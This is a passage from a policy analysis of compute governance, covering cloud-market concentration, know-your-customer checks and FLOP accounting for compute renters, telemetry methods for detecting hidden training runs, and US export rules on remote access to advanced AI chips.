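The more obvious difficulty is that some providers are outside the state's reach. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move their work to a country with looser rules. One possible reply is that foreign providers also need chips, and the supply of chips is far more concentrated than cloud services. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent in early 2024. A 90 per cent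 share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, compared with a total of about 1,350 for the cloud market. Manufacturing is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The United States can use this position to pressure a foreign provider by threatening to withhold its next shipment of chips. Farrell and Newman describe similar pressure in finance, where the US sanctions that President Trump reimposed on Iran in 2018 threatened foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. But a provider that is content with its current chips can ignore the threat, at least until they become outdated. The leverage also comes from the concentration of chipmaking and would exist even if hundreds of firms shared the cloud market equally, so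 it does little to support the claim that a few large cloud firms make control easier.

### Five firms or two hundred

To see how much concentration could save a supervisor, imagine a world with 10 million AI chips. In one version, five providers hold 2 million each. In the other, 200 providers hold 50,000 each. The supervisor examines every provider's systems once a year and reviews every large customer account:

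annual cost = (providers × cost of examining one) + (large accounts × cost of reviewing one)

All the figures below are invented. Reviewing an account always costs $20,000. The first row assumes that every provider costs $2 million to examine and that there are 1,000 large accounts whether the market is concentrated or scattered. The second row assumes that a giant provider costs $10 million to examine and a small one $500,000. It also assumes that each large customer in the scattered market needs accounts with three providers to get enough chips, so the supervisor has 3,000 accounts to review.

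| Assumption | 5 providers | 200 providers |
|---|---|---|
| All providers cost the same to examine | $10m + $20m = $30m | $400m + $20m = $420m |
| Larger providers cost more, and customers in the scattered market hold three accounts each | $50m + $20m = $70m | $100m + $60m = $160m |

The scattered market costs fourteen times as much to supervise on the first set of assumptions and a little over twice as much on the second. Having fewer firms saves money because the supervisor has to repeat some work for each one, such as learning how its billing system records chip use. Each giant in this example is 40 times the size of a small provider, so the supervisor would save nothing on examinations if a giant also cost 40 times as much to examine. That seems unlikely, because a giant probably runs the same software in many of its data centres, and an examiner who understands it at one site mostly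 understands it at the others.

The providers would also save money, because each needs staff to check customers and file reports, and five compliance departments cost less than two hundred. A firm with only 50,000 chips might have nobody who has done such work. However, this comparison covers only the cost of supervision. Large firms can also spend more on lawyers and lobbying, so a supervisor with five firms to watch may find each harder to overrule.

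### Why denial needs more than visibility

Visibility grows roughly in proportion to coverage. A regulator that receives reports on 60 per cent of compute knows about something like 60 per cent of its use. Denial, however, fails if even one provider outside the control is willing to serve the barred user and has enough free chips.

Suppose ten providers hold a million chips each, and one refuses to file reports or turn any customer away. The regulator still has reports on 9 million of the 10 million chips. It will also learn of any project that uses more than a million chips, because that project would need chips from at least one of the other nine providers.

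Some users will choose the tenth provider because it does not report, which makes the rule of proportion misleading. If everyone with something to hide moves there, the regulator sees 90 per cent of all use but almost none of the use that worries it most. Even so, it has cleared nine providers and knows where to direct its investigators.

Partial coverage is much less effective for denying access. A Beijing company that wants 1,000 chips, like the one in the Malaysian example, would need only 0.1 per cent of the uncooperative provider's stock. Even if the other nine providers refuse, the company will still get its chips, perhaps at a higher price. For a customer of that size, 90 per cent coverage may achieve no more than 50 per cent would.

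The result changes when barred customers need more compute. A developer that wants 500,000 chips needs half of the tenth provider's stock. Unless that many chips happen to be idle, the provider would have to drop existing customers or build new data centres, so the refusals of the other nine would cause real delay and expense. If barred developers together want 3 million chips, they can get at most a million, so the control denies them at least two thirds of what they want. Denial depends on how much compute is available outside the control compared with how much the barred users need.

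Conditions fall between the two. A customer will move to the tenth provider only if meeting the condition is more of a burden than moving. Most legitimate customers would probably show proof of identity rather than shift a large project to an unfamiliar cloud. An expensive safety test, or a ban on serving certain clients, might well lead them to leave. Light conditions can therefore work with incomplete coverage, but heavy ones need nearly as much coverage as denial does.

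The same distinction shows what concentration contributes. Return to the imaginary world of 10 million chips, and suppose that each provider has a 5 per cent chance in any year of failing to apply the control, independently of the others. Average coverage is 95 per cent whether there are five providers or two hundred, so visibility is the same on average. But the chance that no provider fails is very different:

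five providers: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent

two hundred providers: 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 per cent

With five providers, barred users can't get access from any of them in about three years out of four, whereas with two hundred, about ten will typically be open to them, with 500,000 chips in total. This is the best reason to think that concentration helps deny access. But when one of the five fails to keep barred users out, 2 million chips become available at once, which is a larger risk. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and firms facing the same commercial pressure may well give in to it together.

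### The comparison with banks

Heim and colleagues model their proposal partly on bank supervision. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act against illicit payments. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can support the most advanced AI than can run a bank, which suggests that these companies should be easier to supervise than banks.

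Bank supervisors have some advantages unrelated to the number of firms. A bank sees a payment's sender, recipient and amount, which is most of the information it needs to spot a suspicious payment. A firm that rents out raw compute sees far less of what its customer is doing. Countries also coordinate their anti-money-laundering standards, and a US firm needs a charter before it can accept federally insured deposits. Heim and colleagues mention chartering or registration as a way to enforce security rules on compute providers.

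The most important difference between banks and cloud providers is what happens to one that ignores the rules. Money is useful because other people accept it, so a rogue bank has to exchange payments with banks that obey the law. If those banks refuse to deal with it, its customers lose much of what they wanted from an account. A developer, however, can train a model entirely on one provider's chips and leave with the weights in a file. The nine cooperative providers in the thought experiment cannot isolate the tenth in this way, because its customers don't need anything from them.

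## What a cloud provider can see and what it can do

Heim and colleagues think the billing and usage records cloud providers already keep could support much of a compute control system. They give providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft and attack, keeping records of who uses compute, verifying what customers do with it, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Providers already have most of the tools they need for record keeping and enforcement. Verification is harder, particularly when a customer wants to hide its work.

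| Role | Feasible with existing tools | Needs new technology | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Locks, guards, firewalls and updates that stop opportunistic attackers | Defences against well-resourced, persistent experts | What security standard the law should set for providers |
| Keeping records | Customer details, chip-hours, power and network use | Very little | Which records a government may demand, especially about customers in other countries |
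| Verifying activity | Identity checks, estimates of total compute, and probably recognition of very large training jobs | Proof of which data or code a customer used, without exposing the rest | How to classify work reliably when customers disguise it |
| Enforcing rules | Suspending an account or reducing its compute | Blocking one particular model wherever it runs | When a provider must act, and how a customer can appeal |

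Providers normally guard the building, maintain the hardware and protect the network, and leave customers to secure their own software and train their own staff. Heim and colleagues think these measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. This matters for compute controls because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other chips, where the original provider can't record its use or cut it off.

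### Checking who the customer is

Suppose the Beijing company in the earlier example opens its account for 1,000 H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore. At sign-up, a provider typically collects names, addresses, payment details and login IP addresses. A customer can falsify much of this, and none of it has to reveal the connection to Beijing.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make providers investigate large customers more thoroughly, as banks do. The customer would have to supply:

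- proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers;
- the identity, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner, which under the US financial rule they cite means anyone who has substantial control of the company or at least 25 per cent of it;
- a general account of what it wants the compute for, and details of anyone to whom it will sublet the chips.

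The provider would check customers' answers against government registers, watch for changes in use, and report to the Commerce Department any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They argued that under a ban, US cloud firms would lose business while China concentrated on its own chips or found access elsewhere. They preferred requiring providers to get a licence before selling compute above a threshold to companies on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that face special export restrictions.

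Large companies already give their banks much of this information, so collecting it should be fairly easy. Verifying it is harder, as US financial regulators have found with shell companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may need to commission intelligence reports on some customers.

The banking precedent also suggests that a legal duty to report achieves little without enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

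### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

Once the subsidiary starts work, the provider meters its use. A thousand chips for 90 days come to 2.16 million chip-hours, which the provider has to record to send a bill. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for converting records like these into an estimate of how many operations a customer has performed:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

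Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rental supplies:

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The earlier estimate for the same rental was about twice as high because it assumed 8-bit numbers. A bill doesn't show which number format a customer uses, so the provider has to allow for both.

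| Number format | Total at 40% utilisation | Total at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have high-impact capabilities. Their developers must carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). On the 16-bit estimate, the rental supplies 31 per cent of that threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would need about 3,250 chips for the same 90 days, or its thousand chips for about 293 days. With 8-bit numbers, it could reach the threshold within the rental by running the chips at 65 per cent of peak speed throughout, which is unlikely for a real training job.

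A provider can improve the estimate with measurements from inside the cluster, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed. Either way, the result is only an upper limit on the size of any one job on that cluster, because the customer might have trained five small models or spent half the time on failed experiments. The result can also understate a model's total training compute, because the customer may have done part of the training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track how fast a customer is using compute as well as the running total. A customer that trains at a very high rate for a short time would then stand out even if it left before reaching a threshold.

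Their example for the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The formula above gives about 38,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, so a rule that relied on their figure would miss some clusters large enough to reach the threshold.

The threshold determines whether the Beijing company faces any extra checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used for models such as GPT-4, which is well above what this rental supplies. Their threshold suits a government worried about the most capable models, but it is less useful for keeping a particular country's companies away from advanced chips. The threshold in the November 2026 export rule covers the cluster.

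### Telling training from running a model

Training and inference use chips differently. In both, the model processes data in a "forward pass" to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. During training in a large cluster, the chips have to stop computing at regular intervals to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, often about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because it depends on when users send requests.

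Data centre operators have to plan for the difference in power use between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 per cent of the power supply free for additional machines, because all the chips reached peak power at the same time, while inference left about 21 per cent.

A customer's order and internet traffic already allow a fair guess at whether the customer is training a model. To test a customer's own description of its work, the provider needs better measurements, and three papers from 2026 try taking them at different points:

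- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second.
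- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole facility and looked for the regular rhythm of training.

| Paper | Evidence | Main result | Result when the operator or customer disguises training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy; false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguises, if the classifier had not seen them before |
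| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detection of the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | Detects at least 96% of training in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hides up to 73% of windows, but a day's monitoring catches at least 87% of runs |

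When few customers are training models, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are training models. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five alarms would be false. Their rates are for 30-second windows, so a provider could reduce random errors by watching for longer, though this would not help with a customer whose ordinary work always resembles training. A provider could reasonably question a customer because of such an alarm, but the alarm would be weak evidence for suspending anyone.

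None of the three papers tested a working cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari found that training across several chips was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging for larger clusters, but they used no more than eight chips. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, one job accounts for 90 per cent of the facility's peak AI power, which could describe a building with a single tenant. A thousand chips in a large shared data centre would account for a much smaller share, so the provider would probably need meters closer to the racks.

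Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more compute, and this may be the most useful finding for a regulator. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In Kimpson and colleagues' small-scale experiments, the best way to hide from the facility meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model to the same standard. If the Beijing company needed 93 per cent more compute, its 90 days of training would become about 174. A developer racing to release a leading model could hardly accept that delay, but one that only wants to avoid notice might.

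The results also depend on who controls the measuring equipment. A cloud firm can generally trust the chip readings if it controls the machine's underlying software. On a "bare metal" rental the customer controls all the software, so the firm would have to rely more on power and network measurements taken outside the machine. The firm could also forge or replay the chip readings. If the regulator suspects the firm, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant hardware, and the other two would need a meter outside the firm's control.

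### From a suspicious reading to a suspension

Heim and colleagues outline a procedure for combining these tools. The provider lists the types of cluster that could efficiently train a leading model and checks the identity of any customer who requests such a cluster. It asks the customer to declare the intended workload, then compares the declaration with the automated classification. If the Singapore subsidiary said it was serving a chatbot but the readings looked like training, the provider would ask for an explanation before going further.

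The law determines when a provider must share its records with the government. It could require a report of every very large training run, or only when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Alternatively, the provider could keep its records and hand them over only in response to a warrant or other legal demand. Reporting every very large run makes it easier for a regulator to combine information from several providers, but exposes more about customers who have done nothing wrong.

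A cloud provider could enforce a rule by slowing a customer's work, taking back some machines, stopping a particular job or closing the account. It could act on its own terms of service, or on information from a government that its own checks had missed. It would struggle to ban a specific model, because without seeing the code or data it cannot tell whether a customer has moved the same model to another account.

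The 2023 US executive order would have let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. It did not explicitly require providers to stop a customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and its enforcement powers did not cover American customers.

### Confidentiality and encrypted computing

A provider could settle many doubts by opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable. Providers promise not to look at customer data unless they must do so to maintain the system or comply with the law.

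Measurements from outside only partly avoid this problem. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code or data. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical traces to recover models' architecture and weights. A very precise probe could therefore reveal trade secrets as well as the type of work, so a regulator would need to limit what the probe recorded and who could see the readings.

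Some chips, including the H100, also support confidential computing, which isolates a customer's code and data so that even the cloud provider cannot read them. The provider can still estimate how much work a customer does by counting chip-hours and measuring power use from outside, but it cannot check claims about what the work contains.

The same technology could eventually help check those claims. A protected part of the chip could certify that a customer had run a required safety test, or had not used certain training data, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that these methods still need testing in commercial use, and that researchers have done less work on checking training than on checking finished models. For now, a provider has to rely on what the customer says about its training data.

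### Resellers and several clouds

If the Singapore subsidiary sublet its thousand chips to 20 other firms, the data-centre operator could calculate the total compute but would not know who had used it. A neocloud that rents to Microsoft is in the same position. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would ask about subletting. That helps only if the reseller keeps good records and tells the truth, so the rule needs to apply to the reseller too.

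A customer can also stay below a threshold by splitting work among several providers. Four rentals like the Beijing company's would supply about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the 16-bit estimate, enough to pass the European threshold if all of it went into one model. But each provider would calculate 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and see no reason to report it.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting the work among providers to stay below a threshold is difficult with a leading model. If a government sets its threshold just above current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few providers have enough chips. The argument is fairly strong for the largest models, but it fails when a threshold is low compared with what many providers can supply, as in the example of the four rentals.

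Training methods that need less communication between sites also make it more practical to split a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that split runs will be hard to detect unless providers share information, though it says it is unclear how often anyone will try. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep improving.

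Providers could compare customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Sending the records to a regulator would avoid direct exchanges between competitors. The regulator would still have to recognise when accounts under different names belonged to the same company, so the ownership checks at sign-up would still matter.

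### The US proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to making some of these checks compulsory. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that US firms that rent out raw computing power verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the firms would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The Commerce Secretary could have imposed "special measures", such as bans or conditions, on particular customers or whole countries.

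Mondaq reports that providers and their resellers would have had a year from the final rule to set up the checks. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, is more than 30 times the compute the thousand chips supply in 90 days.

This proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, even those renting a single ordinary server, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to investigate only the largest users of AI compute. Their scheme, however, could also cover American customers. Critics questioned whether checking every foreign customer would do much against cyber attacks. The US rule would also have missed the rental if the Beijing company had used a Malaysian provider that owned its chips and did not resell an American firm's service, because such a provider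 fit neither of the rule's categories.

The rule drew on two executive orders. A January 2021 order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers, and the 2023 AI order added the reports on training. Revoking the 2023 order in January 2025 removed the basis for the training reports but did not, by itself, cancel the 2021 instruction on identity checks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the department has since withdrawn or revived the rule, so in late 2026 it is safest to treat it as an unfinished proposal. Due diligence under the November 2026 remote-access rule is separate and rests on export law.

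### What the seller of a model service can see

The seller of a model service, by contrast, handles every request and can examine what customers ask for, subject to its privacy commitments. If someone asks for help designing a pathogen, the seller may be able to recognise the request and refuse it while still answering the customer's other questions.

The seller also knows which model is running and can change or withdraw it, so it has control over individual models that a raw-rental provider lacks. But it can't see what a customer does with the answers, or whether the customer is training a different model on chips rented elsewhere. If the Beijing company bought answers from a model service as well as renting its thousand chips, the seller could learn a good deal about the company's questions but nothing about its training run.

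Many requests reach the cloud provider through another company's app. The provider receives the text of each request under the app company's account and may not know which user wrote it. If a user misuses the service, the provider can either close the account, which also cuts off the app's other users, or rely on the app company to find the person responsible.

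## Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

The operator of the Malaysian data centre knows who pays for the Beijing company's thousand chips and could switch them off. It is less clear that US law can make the operator do so, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports and the Beijing company never receives a chip. For years BIS held that selling computing power over a network is not an export. Its rule of November 2026 attaches a licence requirement to the hardware without openly reversing that view. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that it supplies a lot of computing power to restricted customers. An operator also needs a licence to begin such a service with chips it already holds.

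### BIS's advisory opinions

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, apply to goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written answer about how the regulations apply to one set of facts) on firms that sell computing capacity. It concluded that the regulations did not cover this service and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

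A rental can still lead to an export, for example when a customer uses rented machines to design a controlled aircraft part and then downloads the design in another country. Under the 2009 opinion, the cloud provider is not the exporter of that design (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). BIS concluded in 2011 that a provider therefore needs no export licences for foreign technical staff who can access its customers' controlled data. In 2014 BIS applied similar reasoning to software and found no export when people use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

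BIS has treated access as an export in one situation. Since 2016, a company has been able to store controlled technology on many foreign servers if it encrypts the files to a set standard. The export happens only when the company gives someone abroad the means to read the files, such as a password. Renting a chip is different because a customer who logs in to an H100 can use it but learns nothing about how to make one, while someone who can read a secret design has received it.

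Latham & Watkins note that each opinion depends on its facts and concerns the provider's duties, and that BIS never intended the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The opinions also don't address the hardware. Even if renting out chips in Malaysia is not an export, shipping them there from the United States clearly is. BIS already made some licence requirements depend on what the recipient would do with an item, so it could require a licence to ship chips intended for rental without regulating the rental itself. BIS now claims to have done this in 2023.

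### The word "for" in the 2023 rule

In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries if they were "for" a restricted company. The requirement plainly applied if a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary ordered chips for its own server room. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the wording did not expressly cover chips that someone else owned and rented to such a company.

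BIS addressed the gap in the preamble to its 2026 rule, the explanation published with the legal text. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments in which the restricted company is the final recipient or end user. BIS says the control also covers chips shipped on a restricted company's behalf, including chips the company bought through someone else and chips in a data centre where the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. BIS advises firms to report themselves if they broke the requirement.

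BIS has a reasonable case on the language, because "for" is broader than "to". If an exporter ships a thousand chips to a building whose only tenant is a Beijing company, most people would agree that the chips are for the tenant. This reading doesn't contradict the 2009 opinion, which concerned the sale of computing capacity and left open why someone might need a licence to ship the machines.

The objections are mostly about what BIS let companies believe. According to National Law Review, BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited the rental of infrastructure to China. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement was still in force. In its account of that guidance, National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) focuses on restricted companies that receive chips outside China, in places such as Singapore or Malaysia.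 An exporter could easily have concluded that it needed to check who received the chips but not who would log in to use them.

The 50 per cent line is the weakest part of BIS's claim. An exporter might have worked out from the word "for" that a single-tenant data centre was risky, but it could hardly have worked out that the requirement applied to a customer with 51 per cent of the compute and not to one with 49 per cent. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable", which seems fair. Because of them, any firm that supplied a data centre of this kind after 2023 now has to decide whether to disclose conduct it may have had good reason to think was legal.

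### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress thought BIS needed a new statute before it could control rentals. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House passed Lawler's bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

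Both bills would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of BIS's powers, by adding remote access to the activities for which the government may require a licence. Neither would itself forbid any rental, because BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. The bills differ in how much they would let BIS regulate, and the IAPS think tank's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* proposes a scope between the two.

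| | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export regulations | Items on the Commerce Control List | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Cloud services | Any network connection, apparently including model services | Raw rental only | Raw rental and managed platforms |
| Remote users | Any foreign person | Persons tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea | No change recommended to the Senate text quoted in the brief |

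The House bill would also apply only if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use of an item could pose a serious national-security or foreign-policy risk. The range of items is still very broad because it includes anything subject to the regulations, even ordinary products that are not on the control list, which identifies items by technical specification.

IAPS objects that the Senate bill would let a restricted company avoid control by switching products. BIS could require a licence if the company rented bare chips to train a model, but not if it trained the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. The objection is strong because some managed platforms give customers nearly as much freedom as renting bare chips. IAPS would cover any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

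Model services are a harder choice because including them could give BIS clear authority over who may use American AI models, a much larger power than control over rented chips. IAPS warns that Congress would need to set careful limits, but argues that a clear statute covering model services might still be better than leaving the executive branch to stretch powers that Congress designed for other purposes.

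The Senate bill went to the Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging its passage in June, and WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that it had not become law. Bills that have not passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026) will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

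### What section 744.24 covers

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency collects comments. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

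The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the older term finds little. A footnote explains that official documents made this change under Executive Order 14434. The meaning is the same, so an "SI semiconductor" in the rule is an AI chip such as the H100, and "SI models" need not be more capable than people.

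The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section covers the advanced chips that BIS already controlled, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that manufacturers also sell separately. Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value comes from controlled US content. That exemption does not apply here if the seller knows the product will serve a prohibited use, so a foreign company cannot avoid the section by building a controlled US chip into a server.

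The section defines restricted companies as the earlier rules did, by their headquarters and ultimate parent. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the group of arms-embargoed countries has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Singapore company with some Chinese shareholders is harder to classify than a Chinese company's subsidiary. BIS expects data centres to check whether people or companies in the restricted places own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight think this implies a broad reading of "ultimate parent". A small shareholding might call for further questions without bringing the company under the rule.

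A licence is necessary when the data centre provides these companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined speed score of the chips. The section contains no general licence exceptions, and BIS will review applications case by case. The Beijing company would have a better chance of permission to rent its thousand chips than to buy them, since a purchase would face a presumption of denial. One possible reason for the difference is that an operator can end a rental, although the company could keep any model it had already trained.

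### The threshold in hardware

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit falls between 757 and 758 of them:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

National Law Review made similar estimates for newer equipment. A GB200 rack contains 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips and scores about 2,592,000. Four racks total about 10.4 million, which is within the limit, but a fifth would exceed it by raising the total to about 13 million.

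| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Fewest that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Beijing company's thousand H100s, at 15.8 million, are almost a third over the threshold.

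The new threshold is low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to pay attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. If a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, the 95 servers needed to exceed the new threshold draw about one megawatt.

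The section limits how much computing power a data centre can provide at once, but not how long a customer may use it, so a restricted company can still do a good deal of work below the limit. Running 757 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would supply about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Using 8-bit numbers would nearly double the total.

The threshold applies to a data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which BIS defines as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, even if the links are purely digital. WilmerHale describes the threshold as the combined access that restricted companies receive. On that reading, twenty Chinese companies that each rented 50 H100s from one operator would together exceed the threshold, just as the Beijing company does alone.

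This could make the rule stricter for a large provider than for many small ones. A hyperscaler with twenty linked sites outside the United States could supply restricted companies with 757 H100s in total before anyone needed a licence under section 744.24. Twenty independent operators with unlinked sites could supply 757 each, or 15,140 in total. A customer that spread one training run across all twenty might have linked them itself, but it is uncertain whether the definition would cover that, and the operators might not notice.

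The 50 per cent test that BIS reads into the 2023 rule works the other way. A restricted company will rarely use most of a hyperscaler's large site, but it can easily be the main tenant of a small one. Applied to new shipments, the two tests give different results:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s that a restricted company rents | Share of the site | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half of the site? |
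|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | Yes | No |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | No, 6.3 million | Yes |

If BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is right, the exporter needs a licence in all three cases. Otherwise, the small data centre can give a restricted company 80 per cent of its chips without a licence.

### What the seller has to find out

The licence requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. To show it lacks such knowledge, a chip seller has to ask the data centre how it checks its own customers and be able to give BIS the answers. In the running example, the seller must find out whether the Malaysian operator knows who owns the Singapore subsidiary that signed the contract.

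If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a red flag. The seller is then presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. This removes much of the benefit of staying silent. Cautious suppliers may stop selling chips to an operator that keeps its customer list confidential.

The presumption should work quite well at getting operators to collect ownership records. It does less to ensure the records are accurate, because an operator can pass on a shell company's false list of shareholders in good faith. The seller is also a poor substitute for an inspector, since it profits from the sale and has no general power to search the data centre.

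BIS can also inform a company individually that particular items or destinations need a licence. This helps when the government has intelligence about a data centre that a supplier could not reasonably discover.

### Chips already in place

A data centre might take on its first restricted customers a year after its chips arrive, so the original exporter cannot have known about them. BIS classifies this change as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in their racks and belong to the same operator. If the chips begin to supply more than the threshold to restricted companies, the operator or another responsible party needs a licence.

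National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a duty for suppliers to notify buyers in advance that a later change to the restricted use will require authorisation. The notice makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance. But the operator still has to monitor its customers, because a customer can become restricted if a Chinese company buys it.

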